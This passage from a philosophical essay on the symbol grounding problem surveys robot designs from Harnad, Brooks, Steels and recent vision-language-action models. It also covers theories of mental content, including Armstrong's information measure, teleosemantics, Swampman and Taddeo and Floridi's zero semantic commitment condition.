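This is a fair criticism of the chips, but Chalmers could specify chips that also release the right chemicals at the right times. If Lerchner says that experience would still disappear, he needs to explain what happens to the woman halfway through the operation, when her remaining neurons receive exactly the signals they always did and so cannot register any loss. His view is also in tension with his claim that experience must do physical work in causing a report such as "I am in pain". After the operation, she would give the same report without any experience. This implies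 that something other than experience can cause the report equally well, though that is not a contradiction, since different causes can have the same effect.

Chalmers's argument is not decisive either, because it relies on the judgement that a person who functions normally could not be so wrong about her own experience. Someone with strong independent reasons to think that experience needs living cells could give up that judgement.

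### Robots and moral status

Lerchner agrees that sensors and motors solve the *referential* part of the symbol grounding problem by giving a robot's symbols the link to outside things that Harnad's dictionary lacks. But he denies that this link gives the robot experience, and calls the belief that it does the *transduction fallacy*. A weather model that receives live measurements does not become the atmosphere, and a robot's controller works only on the numbers that its sensors deliver. Lerchner could therefore accept that the robot's symbol CUP refers to cups while denying that the robot has any experience of understanding it.

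He also accepts that a non-biological system could be conscious if it had the right physical constitution. But he concludes that digital systems cannot be *moral patients* (beings whose interests matter morally for their own sake), and that even highly capable AI will be a tool. He thinks safety researchers can therefore set aside questions about AI welfare and concentrate on the risk of people mistaking machines for conscious beings.

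This conclusion does not follow even if all seven steps are sound. They would show only that no machine is conscious *merely because* of the program it runs. A running computer is also a physical object, and the steps do not settle whether its physical activity is the kind that produces consciousness. The philosopher Ron Chrisley, whose objection Bishop and Nasuto discuss, makes a related point with an analogy from motor racing. Driving a McLaren is not enough to win a Grand Prix, but it doesn't follow that a McLaren cannot win or that the car contributes nothing. Computation could likewise be one of several conditions that together produce consciousness.

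Bishop and Nasuto accept the logic, but reply that the physical processes would produce the consciousness and that "computation" would only be a label for some of them. That still allows a machine with the right processes to be conscious. Their candidate for the right process is the way a living thing continually produces and repairs the parts that keep it alive, which gives it a stake in what happens to it. Computers do not do this. As evidence that living tissue alone is not enough, they cite a mobile robot controlled by a culture of rat neurons, which showed no sign of understanding. But most theories would probably predict this result, so it is weak evidence about what the robot lacked.

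### An easy and a hard grounding problem

Lerchner's concession about sensors resembles a distinction Müller draws in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2015). Müller models it on Chalmers's two problems of consciousness, which are to explain abilities such as focusing attention and to explain why experience accompanies them. The *easy* grounding problem is to explain the function of meaning and the behaviour it makes possible, and to reproduce both in artificial agents. The *hard* one is to explain how physics gives rise to meaning at all. Müller thinks the hard problem involves consciousness, because the experience of understanding is part of what we call understanding.

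He applies this to the AI researcher Luc Steels, who announced in 2008 that the symbol grounding problem had been solved by robots that communicate about what they perceive. Müller objects that people outside the robots defined success and programmers supplied the settings that achieve it. He grants that the robots partly model the function of language, but remarks that "a model of lactation does not produce milk". Even the easy problem may not be solved. Ezequiel Di Paolo and colleagues argue that such systems lack the right functional organisation because they have no desires and no precarious life to maintain. Müller still recommends working on the easy problem. He thinks the hard one may be badly formed if the corresponding problem about consciousness is badly formed.

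Müller's hard problem seems to combine two questions: what makes a state about cups, and what it is like to understand that it is about cups. A robot's memory can list a bed where there is none, and we might be able to explain what makes the entry false without explaining experience. Searle would disagree. Thompson reports his view that a state cannot be about anything in its own right unless it could, at least in principle, become conscious. If so, an unconscious robot's record of the bed is about a bed only for the people who read it, however well the robot navigates.

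## Grounding through sensors and action

Even Lerchner concedes that sensors and motors can link a robot's symbols to things outside it. Researchers who try to build this link disagree about how much of it a designer may supply and whether a robot well connected to the world needs symbols at all.

### Harnad's hybrid design

Harnad begins with two abilities, discriminating and identifying, and gives each its own kind of internal state.

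His system discriminates between objects using *iconic representations*, which are shape-preserving copies of the patterns they cast on its sensors. To compare two mugs, the robot lays one copy over the other and measures how badly they fit. This works just as well for objects the robot cannot name.

Icons alone are not enough to identify an object, because a cup casts a different pattern from every angle and the patterns of cups blend into those of bowls and jugs. Harnad therefore adds *categorical representations*, which are icons filtered down to the features that reliably separate members of a category from anything the robot might confuse with them. These features depend on the alternatives. In a kitchen with only cups and plates, height would be enough to identify a cup, but if there were also bowls, the representation might have to include the handle.

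A few filters may be innate, but Harnad expects most to be learned, and he suggests a neural network could learn them. The network receives an icon and produces a name, someone corrects it, and it adjusts the weights it gives to different features until it gets the names right.

A robot that outputs CUP whenever it faces a cup still has no symbol in Harnad's strict sense, because the name does not combine with anything. He calls a collection of such names "an inert taxonomy". The last step is to combine names into statements about categories, such as his example "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes". Someone who has learned from experience to pick out horses and stripes could use this formula to recognise the first zebra they see. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from the two simpler names, and Harnad thinks the rest of a language could be grounded in the same way.

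Replacing CUP with G0417 throughout changes nothing in this robot, just as in the planner described earlier. But if someone swapped the names "horse" and "cup" and left the filters in place, the robot would bring a horse when its owner asked for a cup. Harnad calls this a *dedicated* symbol system because the filters constrain what its symbols can mean. He proposes two tests for such a system, which must have the eight properties of a symbol system and be able to discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. He admits that a system could pass both tests and still lack subjective meaning.

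The formula's weak point is the "&", which doesn't specify how the horse and the stripes are related. A horse standing behind a striped fence sets off both filters but is not a zebra. To exclude it, the robot has to register that the stripes are *on* the horse. Combining grounded names is therefore harder than it looks in the example.

### Whether the link must be analogue

Harnad describes icons as analogue copies. Honavar, in *A Note on the Symbol Grounding Problem and its Solution*, objects that "analogue" is vague. If it means "continuous", grounding depends on whether the physical world is continuous, which physicists have not settled. Honavar thinks grounding depends instead on the transfer of energy between a system and its surroundings, as when light changes the charges in a camera or a current moves an arm. On this view, a symbol's meaning comes from its role in the causal loop that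 runs out through the motors and back through the sensors.

MacLennan reaches a similar conclusion in *Grounding analog computers*. The variables of an analogue computer change smoothly and those of a digital computer change in steps, but people interpret both by attaching meanings to the variables. If a physical link to the environment can give the states of one kind of machine a meaning of their own, it can do the same for the other.

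The cup robot supports both critics. Its camera produces a grid of whole numbers, yet the robot can lay one image over another and measure the mismatch. This works because neighbouring points on the cup stay neighbours in the image, whether or not the brightness values are continuous. The objections therefore do not undermine the more useful part of Harnad's idea, that the early stages of perception preserve shape and the later ones discard it.

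Honavar also doubts that grounding requires learning. Harnad allows that some grounding could be wired in from birth, in which case the learning would have happened through evolution. Honavar asks whether the meaning would then belong to the organism, the species or the gene. If a manufacturer installs a cup detector in a robot, the same question arises about the robot and its designers.

### Robots without central symbols

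Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT's AI laboratory, thought that grounding would make most symbols unnecessary. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) proposes the *physical grounding hypothesis*, that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world. Harnad could agree with this, but Brooks adds that once engineers accept it, they soon stop needing traditional symbols, because the world is "its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough.

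His robots used a *subsumption architecture*, a stack of simple controllers that each connect sensors to motors. The robot Allen had three layers:

1. The first treats every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, which weakens with the square of the distance. It adds up the pushes and moves the robot in the resulting direction. It also stops the robot if something is directly ahead.
2. The second chooses a random heading every ten seconds or so and adds it to the pushes.
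3. The third looks for distant places and steers towards them, using the turning of the wheels to check where the robot has actually gone.

A higher layer can override signals from a lower one, but the lower layer keeps working. Allen could therefore explore a room and still dodge people, although no part of it contained a plan for doing both.

Another robot, Herbert, took empty drink cans from people's desks. A laser system found can-shaped objects and lined the robot up with them, but it sent no message to the arm. The arm's controllers began to search when they detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke a beam of infrared light between its fingers. If a person placed a can there, Herbert carried it off just as it would a can it had found.

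The group also wrote a program that followed moving objects. One routine tracked a blob in the image and another looked for motion, and the program switched between them whenever one failed. It followed a mug moved by hand, a pink plastic flamingo and a rubbish bin on a string. Brooks points out that nothing in the program corresponds to an identifiable object. An observer could fairly say that the robot was following the mug, but the robot had no state that was about mugs as opposed to flamingos. People can use concepts to predict what a robot does even when no single state inside it matches those concepts.

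To support his approach, Brooks points out that single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He infers that moving and sensing are the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once these are in place. The dates also fit another explanation, which he considers, that progress sped up because symbols had evolved. He replies that symbol-based robots performed worse than his own. That was evidence about the robots of 1990, but it doesn't show that symbols are unnecessary in general.

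Brooks's robot Toto shows that he accepted some forms of representation. As Toto moved around, an unused controller became dedicated to each new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, and formed links with the controllers for neighbouring landmarks. When someone pressed a button to choose a destination, activity spread from that place through the links and steered the robot there. Toto could therefore head for somewhere beyond the range of its sensors. Its controllers count as representations because they stood for places and the robot used them that way. A historical article, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes Brooks's later explanation that he had rejected traditional representations and explicit goals, but not "partial models of the world". He mainly opposed a central store of general-purpose symbols. Yet a robot that takes orders such as "bring John's cup" has to connect names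 to things, even if it stores those connections in many places.

### Keeping a name attached to an object

Perceptual anchoring deals with the names of individual objects, such as cup-22. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, gave the problem a general definition and identified three operations, which they called find, track and reacquire. They illustrated it with an unmanned aircraft that watched traffic and a robot that moved around an office.

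The method connects two systems, which Coradeschi and Loutfi describe. The symbol system contains names for individuals and *predicates* such as "white". The perceptual system contains *attributes*, which are measurable properties such as hue, and *percepts*, which are sets of measurements that seem to come from one physical object. The robot also needs to know which values of an attribute fit which predicate, for instance which hues and brightnesses count as white. Suppose the planner asks for cup-22 and describes it as a white cup. In outline, the robot proceeds as follows:

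1. **Find.** Compare the description with every current percept. If one fits, create a record, the *anchor*, that links cup-22 to this percept. The anchor includes the position that the arm will need.
2. **Track.** As the robot or the cup moves, match new measurements to the anchor and update it.
3. **Reacquire.** If a toaster hides the cup, keep the anchor and use it to predict what to look for. When a matching percept appears, update the anchor and return to step 2.

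The first step can fail because the evidence is ambiguous, as Karlsson, Bouguerra and colleagues discuss. Two white cups may fit the description equally well, or a single cup may fit only in part, for example if its handle is turned away from the camera. *Perceptual Anchoring of Symbols for Action* (Coradeschi and Saffiotti, 2001) allows for partial matches. It also covers indefinite references, such as an order for "a cup", which is easier to carry out than an order for "the cup" because any cup will do.

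The third step has a different weakness. If someone swaps two identical cups while the robot is looking away, the robot will attach the name to the wrong one, and no measurement of the cups' appearance will reveal this. General knowledge can prevent some errors. For example, a robot that knows that knives cut can expect one apple to become two halves. However, many anchoring systems cannot pass such knowledge from the planner to the perceptual side.

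Anchoring determines which object "cup-22" names at a given moment, but it presupposes the meanings of "cup" and "white". If programmers wrote the rules for these words, they supplied part of the grounding.

### Words that robots invent

Luc Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, points out that by the early 1970s a robot named Shakey could obey orders such as going to the next room and approaching a big pyramid. But its designers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" should mean and programmed those meanings in. Steels thinks that training a robot on labelled examples does not fully solve this problem, because people still choose the examples and supply the words. He set out to remove this human contribution by building agents that form their own categories and invent their own names for them.

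They do so by playing *language games*. In the first large experiment, which ran from 1999 to 2001, agents played about real scenes in front of them and travelled over the internet between sites in Antwerp, Brussels, Paris, Tokyo and other cities, according to Steels, in *The Talking Heads experiment*. They looked through cameras at a whiteboard with coloured shapes. Later versions used humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall. In a colour game, two robots walk up to a table with several coloured samples on it, and the game runs like this:

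1. The speaker secretly chooses one sample and looks for a colour category that fits it and none of the others. If it has none, it creates one or adjusts an old one.
2. It says the word that it links most strongly to this category. If it has no word, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado".
3. The hearer looks up the category that it links most strongly to the word and points to the sample that fits best.
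4. If the hearer is wrong or doesn't know the word, the speaker points to the right sample.

Each link between a word and a category has a strength from 0 to 1. In computer simulations of the game by Steels's group, a new link starts at 0.5. After a successful game, both agents add 0.1 to the link they used. The speaker subtracts 0.1 from the word's links to other categories, and the hearer subtracts 0.1 from the links between that category and other words. After a failure, both subtract 0.1 from the link they used. Suppose a hearer links both "wabado" and "bolima" to its category for reds, each with a strength of 0.5. After five successful games with "wabado", its link has a strength of 1 and the link for "bolima" has a strength of 0. Words that happen to succeed early are used more often, so they succeed more often, until the whole group uses one word for the category.

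The categories change as well. Each consists of one or more units, and each unit has a favourite colour *m*. The unit's response to a colour *x* is

exp(−½ Σ ((*xᵢ* − *mᵢ*)/σ)²),

where *i* runs over the three numbers that describe a colour. The response is 1 at the favourite colour and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate that σ controls. The category's response is a weighted sum over its units, and the category with the strongest response wins. Success increases the weights of the units that responded, while all weights slowly decay. Categories that do not help an agent to communicate therefore tend to fade.

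The simulations used groups of ten agents and showed them four colour chips at a time from a set of 1,269. Agents that only practised telling chips apart succeeded almost every time within 1,000 games. Agents that also named the chips for one another reached about 90% success in communication within 10,000 games, whereas pointing at random would succeed 25% of the time. The group also measured how far apart two agents' sets of categories were on average, with 0 for identical sets:

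| | Agents in the same group | Agents in different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Telling chips apart only | 9.2 to 9.8 | 10.1 to 11.3 |
| Naming them as well | 0.3 to 0.6 | 3.8 to 6.1 |

Naming led the agents within a group to agree on both the names of colours and the boundaries between them. But separate groups ended up with different categories, even though all the agents had the same simulated eyes and saw chips from the same set. So for these agents, which colours a word applied to depended on the other speakers as well as on the sensors.

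Steels concluded that the symbol grounding problem had been solved. His agents generated their own categories, connected them to the world through their sensors, and agreed on words for them. He regards their success in the games as the objective test. The experiments show that a machine can acquire a usable colour word without anyone defining it or labelling examples. Müller is right that people defined success for the robots, but it is unclear how much this weakens Steels's conclusion, since humans don't choose the conditions under which they learn to speak either.

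The colour robots also needed their distinctions only for the game. Cangelosi (2011), in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, describes a simulation in which agents search for food in a flat world of mushrooms and toadstools. Eating mushrooms improves their chances of survival and reproduction, and eating toadstools reduces them, so the distinction matters to the agents' survival within the simulation. Over the generations, the agents evolve networks that sort the two kinds and a shared vocabulary for them.

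### From basic words to composed ones

A word such as "wabado" is still only a label. An agent must combine words to say that a sample is *not* wabado, or that it is beside something bolima. Steels reports other games in which robots developed words for spatial relations and ways to mark whose point of view they were describing, so his method is not, in principle, limited to labels.

Cangelosi divided the grounding problem into three parts: how an agent links symbols to things, how it develops relations among the symbols, and how a group comes to share them. In 2011 he agreed with Steels that researchers had made good progress on the first and third, but thought the second was not really solved. Most models contained very little grammar, or their programmers had built in the grammatical categories. He also asked why, if grounding was solved, nobody had built a robot that learns language as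 children do.

Cangelosi and Riga had tested one small part of this in 2006. They used *grounding transfer*, in which a new word gets its connection to the world from words that already have one, as "zebra" does in Harnad's example. A simulated robot first learned basic actions by imitation, such as closing its left or right arm, and learned a name for each. It then learned new words from verbal descriptions alone. "Grab", for instance, meant closing both arms, and "carry" meant grabbing and moving forward. The robot could then grab when told to, without having been shown how.

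This goes further than recognising a zebra, since the robot had to produce the new behaviour itself. But closing the left arm and closing the right arm are easy to combine because they barely interfere with each other. Adding movements together is not enough for an order such as "empty the cup before you put it in the dishwasher", which depends on sequence and on keeping track of one object.

### Vision-language-action models

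Many robots of 2025 and 2026 use a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and produces motor commands. *Physical AI* includes these models among its "foundation models" for robots, which are large networks that engineers train broadly and then reuse for many tasks. Developers usually begin with a network that has already learned from images and text on the web, so it learns relations among words, which Cangelosi found missing in earlier robots, before it learns to control an arm. Harnad had predicted that this order would fail, and that the only route from sense to symbols was "from the ground up".

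The network gives each patch of an image a vector, as a language model does with each piece of text. Its layers combine these with the vectors for the instruction, so the word "mug" can affect how the network processes the part of the image that shows a mug. Models commonly turn these vectors into movement in one of two ways. OpenVLA, a model from 2024, divides each component of a movement into 256 steps and picks one, much as a language model picks the next word. π0.5, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025, starts with random numbers and gradually refines them into a short series of smooth movements. It can first write itself a simpler instruction, such as "pick up the plate". Both models learned largely from recordings of people operating robots. After each movement or short series, the robot takes new images and the process repeats.

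π0.5 was tested in homes that were not in its training data, and was also asked to move kinds of objects missing from its robot data. It did noticeably worse with these unfamiliar objects when it was trained without the web data. The network had therefore learned something from pictures and text about which things the objects' names apply to, without having handled those things. This is a partial success for the route that Harnad rejected. But a captioned picture also pairs a sensory pattern with a name, which is the kind of example he wanted a neural network to learn from, so the result counts more against his order of construction than against his account of categories.

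Other tests show that a robot can succeed at a task while hardly using the words of the instruction. LIBERO is a popular set of simulated household tasks on which several models have scored above 90%. LIBERO-PRO, a harder version released in 2025, changes the objects, their starting positions, the wording of the instructions or the surroundings. With these changes, scores fell as low as zero. Some models still made the grasping movement when the target was replaced with an irrelevant object, and made the same movements when the instruction was garbled.

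If a scene always comes with the same task in training, the network can predict the right movement from the image alone, without learning what the words apply to. Such a robot could pick up a mug on request without having connected the word to the object. To test for this connection, a tester can keep the scene the same and change the word from "mug" to "bowl", then keep the word "mug" and move the mug. The hand should go to the bowl in the first case and follow the mug in the second. The LIBERO-PRO failures show that a high score on familiar tasks is poor evidence of grounding, but they do not show that all such models ignore words, because the models tested were adapted to a limited set of simulated scenes. Passing both checks would show only that the word guides the robot's hand to mugs, and philosophers disagree about whether this is enough for the word to refer to them.

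## What makes an internal state refer, and sometimes misrepresent

Suppose a robot reaches for the mug whenever someone says "mug", wherever the mug is. Most philosophers of cognitive science would say that a state inside its network refers to mugs only if it also carries information about mugs and has the function of doing so.

### Five notions of grounding

People who call a word or an internal state "grounded" can mean quite different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five notions:

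| Notion | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | The word "Paris", or a map of Paris, and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word and perceptual or motor states in the same system | "Football" and stored impressions of kicking, of a pitch and of the sound of the ball |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and the words "unmarried" and "male" |
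| Communicative | Two speakers' ways of taking the same words | A listener asks for a garbled remark again until both take it the same way |
| Epistemic | Words and a store of information | MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, checks symptoms against its medical rules |

They argue that only referential grounding can solve Harnad's problem, because the other four kinds of grounding connect representations only to other representations. MYCIN's rules, for example, are themselves symbols that need a meaning. Two speakers can settle on a shared use of a word only if each already has thoughts about something. Relational grounding explains words through other words, as a dictionary does, though they allow an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences people draw with them.

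Their case against sensorimotor grounding matters most because Harnad's own solution is sensorimotor. Linking "football" to a stored impression of a ball doesn't explain what makes the impression about balls. If the answer is that it resembles them, then the claim that resemblance makes it about them needs its own defence. This objection is slightly unfair to Harnad, whose icons are produced by light reflected from real objects and so are causally connected to the world. But he also denies that resemblance alone gives an image its meaning, and he doesn't explain what more an icon needs.

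Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that any account of referential grounding is only more language, a description of grounding rather than grounding itself. That is true of every theory and is not a flaw, since a theory of digestion does not have to digest anything. A theory of grounding has to state the condition that a frog or a robot must meet for its internal states to refer.

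### Tracking a feature of the world

The simplest condition for an internal state to refer to something is that the state tracks it. In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes that a variable *X* inside an agent is a symbol for a feature *x* of the world, within a set of environments *E*, if and only if knowing *X* lets one predict *x* well within *E*. He includes the environments because people who deny that a machine understands something usually argue by finding a situation in which it goes wrong.

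One way to measure how well *X* predicts *x* is their *mutual information*:

*I(X; x)* = *H(x)* − *H(x | X)*

Here *H(x)* is the uncertainty about *x*, in bits, and *H(x | X)* is the average uncertainty that remains once you know *X*. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Armstrong's example in *Syntax vs semantics alarm better example than thermostat* is a greenhouse alarm that goes off when the opening door breaks an electric circuit. Suppose that people can get in only through the door, that nothing else ever opens it, and that someone gets in on 50 nights out of 100. Before you listen for the alarm, you are as uncertain as you would be about a coin toss. Afterwards you are certain, so the alarm carries 1 bit of information about whether anyone is inside. Now add a window and some wind:

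| What happens | Nights | Person inside | Circuit | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone comes in by the door | 40 | Yes | Broken | On |
| Someone comes in by the window | 10 | Yes | Intact | Off |
| The wind opens the door | 10 | No | Broken | On |
| Nothing | 40 | No | Intact | Off |

If the alarm sounds, the chance that someone is inside is 40/50, or 0.8. If it is silent, the chance is 10/50, or 0.2. Either way, the remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits. The alarm now carries only about 0.28 bits of information about whether someone is inside, but still 1 bit about the circuit. Armstrong concludes that if the alarm's internal variable means anything, its meaning is much closer to the state of the circuit than to the presence of a person.

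Better detectors work in more environments. A heat camera catches a burglar at the window, but it fails if someone paints over the lens, and a bear can set it off. An attentive guard is harder to fool. Armstrong doesn't expect any agent to track anything perfectly. The ranking also has exceptions, since a burglar who paints over the camera and then uses the door will still trip the cheap door alarm. On this account, grounding comes in degrees that engineers can measure, which makes the account more practical than most philosophical proposals.

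### Why correlation cannot explain error

On a windy night the alarm sounds in an empty greenhouse, and the owner calls it a false alarm. It was false only if it was supposed to be about people. The correlations don't support that reading, because the alarm matched the circuit on all 100 nights, more closely than it matched the presence of people.

If we list everything that can set off any given internal state ("a person at the door, or the wind, or an earthquake") and treat the whole list as the condition it represents, the state can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or" in the list.

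Armstrong could answer that he requires only good prediction, so the alarm can be a symbol for people and still be wrong on 20 nights in 100. But the alarm also predicts other things fairly well, with a different set of errors for each, and the correlations don't determine which errors are the real ones. Armstrong accepts a similar result for a network that learns from pictures of black cats and white dogs. Its output tracks "cat" and "black" equally well, and he holds that within those pictures there is no real question which of the two it means. That is reasonable for those pictures, but if someone later shows the network a white cat and it gives the answer it gave for dogs, the answer is a mistake if the output means "cat" and not if it means "black".

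Using reliability to decide what a state represents can even give the wrong content. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that an animal does well to raise many false alarms about predators, since missing one predator may be fatal. Suppose a rabbit bolts at 100 rustles, five caused by foxes and the rest by wind. Its alarm state is far better evidence of wind than of a fox, but the alarm is mistaken when wind causes it.

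Fodor tried to explain error using causes alone, in a theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls *asymmetric dependency*. Roughly, a cause counts as an error if it triggers the state only because something else does, and not the other way round. A fox at dusk may trigger a child's DOG state because it looks like a dog. If dogs did not trigger the state, foxes wouldn't either, but dogs would still trigger it after the child learned to tell foxes apart. So the state means *dog*. The rule gives an awkward result for the greenhouse alarm. People trigger the alarm only because a broken circuit does, while a broken circuit would trigger it even if people never came. By this rule, the alarm is about the circuit, and people count as errors. The owner blames the wind for a much simpler reason, which is that she installed the alarm to catch intruders.

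### Functions and failures

*Teleosemantics* generalises the owner's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, on such theories, what a mental state is about depends at least partly on functions. Millikan was among the first to develop one, in 1984, and Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea have since defended their own versions.

Most versions explain functions by history, so that hearts are for pumping because past hearts helped animals to survive by pumping. In the form that Coelho Mollo and Millière adopt, an internal state represents something if it meets three conditions:

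1. The state carries information about the thing.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state for carrying that information.
3. The system uses the state because of the information it carries.

The second condition allows for error because a thing can fail to perform its function, as when a calculator gets 7 × 8 wrong. Certain cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. In the illusion called Kanizsa's triangle, people see the sides of a triangle that nobody has drawn. The cells respond as though an edge were there, and so they misrepresent. Every effect carries information about its cause, so the third condition is needed so that not every effect counts as a representation. Smoke over an empty forest carries information about a fire, but it represents the fire only for a creature that uses it.

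Teleosemanticists disagree about which part of a system fixes content. Millikan separates the *producer* of a signal, such as a monkey giving an alarm call, from its *consumers*, the monkeys that respond. David Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains that the consumers' behaviour determines the call's meaning, which is the circumstance in which that behaviour helps them survive. If they run up a tree, and climbing trees saves monkeys from leopards, the call means that there is a leopard, even if the caller saw only a moving branch. Neander gives more weight to what the producer responds to. Shea also allows content to be fixed by relations among internal states that mirror relations among things outside, as on a map.

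### The frog and the pellet

When a fly crosses in front of a frog, cells in the frog's retina fire and its tongue shoots out. The frog also snaps at a small pellet flicked past it. Judged by correlation alone, the cells track small, dark, moving things, and a pellet is one, so their response is not an error. On a teleosemantic view, it can be. In Cojocariu's account, frogs whose detectors misfired at shadows and pellets went hungry, while those that reliably tracked flies survived and bred. The state therefore has the function of indicating flies, and it misrepresents when a pellet triggers it.

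The same selection history fits several descriptions of what the frog's detector represents. Around ponds, small, dark, moving things were usually flies, and flies were food, so selection favoured frogs that responded to all three. PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content* describes this indeterminacy as the main objection to such theories. Millikan's emphasis on the consumer favours *frog food*, because the tongue and stomach help the frog only when they receive something nourishing. Neander favours *small, dark, moving thing*, because that is what the detector can respond to. On her view, the frog perceives the pellet correctly, even though the pellet isn't nourishing.

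Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided to demand that a scientific explanation assign an internal state one exactly determined content. They may be right about frogs. A biologist can cite size and movement to explain why a frog snaps, and food to explain why frogs have the detector, without choosing one of these as the detector's content.

This ambiguity is harder to accept in a robot. Suppose that in the kitchen where it was trained, all the cups were white and nothing else was. In a new house, it picks up a white candle. It has either mistaken the candle for a cup or correctly found a white thing, and its training doesn't settle which, just as with the black cats. A history of selection can separate foxes from wind, because only foxes mattered to the rabbit's ancestors, but not features that always occurred together during that history.

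### Swampman

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and the molecules there assemble, by chance, into an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate, *Swampman*, talks about philosophy and reaches for a cup of coffee. But he has no history of evolution or learning, so the usual teleosemantic view implies that his states have no functions and are about nothing, and that he does not believe there is a cup in front of him.

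Many people find this absurd. An informal survey of philosophers in *Teleosemantics and Swampman* found that it was the most important reason they had for not adopting teleosemantics. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* puts the intuition in the words of Shakespeare's Shylock, asking whether Swampman has not eyes, hands and senses like anyone else. The verdict also means that two physically identical beings can differ in what their thoughts are about, so content does not supervene on what is inside a thinker's head at the time. (Putnam's Twin Earth argument reaches a similar conclusion by varying the thinker's surroundings.)

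Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that an untrained network's states would refer to nothing, even if its random starting weights happened to equal those of a trained network. There would be no objective basis for counting some of its outputs as correct and others as mistakes. Even a brief period of training would begin to provide that basis.

Swampman is a freak of chance, so an intuition about him is weak evidence against a theory that handles ordinary cases well. But we could correctly predict his next move by crediting him with Davidson's beliefs. If he has no beliefs, the theory has a drawback, because content in the teleosemantic sense isn't needed to explain what a creature does next. It explains how the creature's states came to be there and what would count as their failing.

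A copy of a trained robot's network exists because of what the original's states did in training, so it continues their history, much as offspring continue their parents'. Copied software therefore doesn't raise the Swampman problem, which applies only to duplicates that arise by accident and so have no history.

### The zero semantic commitment condition

The frog was born with its detector, and people chose the robot's training. For Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, either fact would be enough to disqualify a solution. They require an artificial agent to develop the meanings of its symbols from scratch, and in 2005 they turned this into a test, the *zero semantic commitment condition*:

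- **No innatism.** The agent must not start with any meanings built in.
- **No externalism.** Nobody who already has meanings may supply the agent with any.
- **Own resources allowed.** The agent may use its own sensors, motors and programs, as long as these are not already semantic.

They applied the test to eight proposals from the previous fifteen years, and all of them failed. The proposals included Harnad's and several that grew out of behaviour-based robotics like Brooks's.

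Taddeo and Floridi argue against Harnad using an imaginary robot, PERC, which has a camera and neural networks and is supposed to form a category such as "quadruped animal". If a trainer corrects the networks, the category comes from the trainer's choice of examples and feedback. If the networks look for patterns without correction, they still need built-in biases and feature detectors, which someone had to choose, and a person has to check afterwards whether the resulting groups make sense. They conclude that the meaning is extrinsic in both cases.

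The last step of this argument is weak. A person who checks a network's groups only identifies what the network had already formed. The point about built-in biases is too broad, because evolution also gave frogs and people tendencies to notice some things and ignore others. If every such tendency counts as a ready-made meaning, no animal has ever grounded anything.

### A robot with two machines

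Taddeo and Floridi offered their own solution two years later. In the *action-based semantics* of Taddeo and Floridi, in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, the first meanings of an agent's symbols are the internal states that its own actions put it in. Their example is FOTOC, a robot that moves around a laboratory and has a light sensor on each side. It consists of two machines. Machine 1 deals with the surroundings, and Machine 2 deals only with the states of Machine 1. In outline, it works like this:

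1. FOTOC turns left by 32 degrees. This interaction, *e*, puts Machine 1 into an internal state, *S* = *f(e)*.
2. Machine 1 passes the state on. Machine 2 registers less detail, so it receives only something like "left turn".
3. Machine 2 searches its memory for an input that it cannot tell apart from this one. If it finds one, it reuses the symbol stored there.
4. If it finds none, it takes an unused symbol from its stock, pairs it with the state and stores the pair.

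The symbol is therefore *g(f(e))*, where *e* is what the robot did. If Machine 2 is too coarse to distinguish left from right, a single symbol will cover all turns, and FOTOC will have a general term that nobody defined. How much detail each machine registers depends on its hardware.

At this stage, the symbol names the turn FOTOC made, regardless of whether FOTOC was avoiding a chair or moving at random. Taddeo and Floridi compare FOTOC to a sunflower, which follows the sun without any semantic resources.

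They also explain how such robots could come to use their symbols consistently without a teacher. Early robots pair symbols and states haphazardly. Under Hebb's rule, a principle from neuroscience that connections grow stronger when the things they connect are active together, the pairings that occur most often become fixed. Robots that learn this way could spread through simulated evolution, in which robots get extra energy from each part of the environment where they do well, without a programmer selecting them.

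The proposal has trouble explaining how a symbol can be wrong. Suppose FOTOC's wheels spin on a wet floor, so that Machine 1 enters its left-turn state while the robot goes straight on. The symbol is false only if it names the turn rather than the internal state. But then something has to make it about turns, and a regular causal connection was not enough to do this for the greenhouse alarm. Taddeo and Floridi are also more lenient with FOTOC than with PERC. They treat PERC's built-in feature detectors as semantic resources, but not the hardware that determines which of FOTOC's turns count as the same.

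### Müller's dilemma

Müller argues that no agent, including FOTOC, could satisfy the zero semantic commitment condition. A symbol has meaning for an agent only if the agent can use it rightly or wrongly, and an agent that isn't trying to do anything can do neither. If FOTOC has goals, then something built in or supplied from outside makes some results better than others, and Taddeo and Floridi had rejected earlier robots for that reason. If it has no goals, it cannot succeed or fail, and its symbols have no more meaning than the turning of the sunflower.

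The energy bonus shows how hard the dilemma is to avoid. It sets a standard of success by making stable pairings better for the robot than unstable ones. If Taddeo and Floridi reply that energy has no meaning, so the robot receives no *semantic* help, Harnad can say the same about the biases of his networks.

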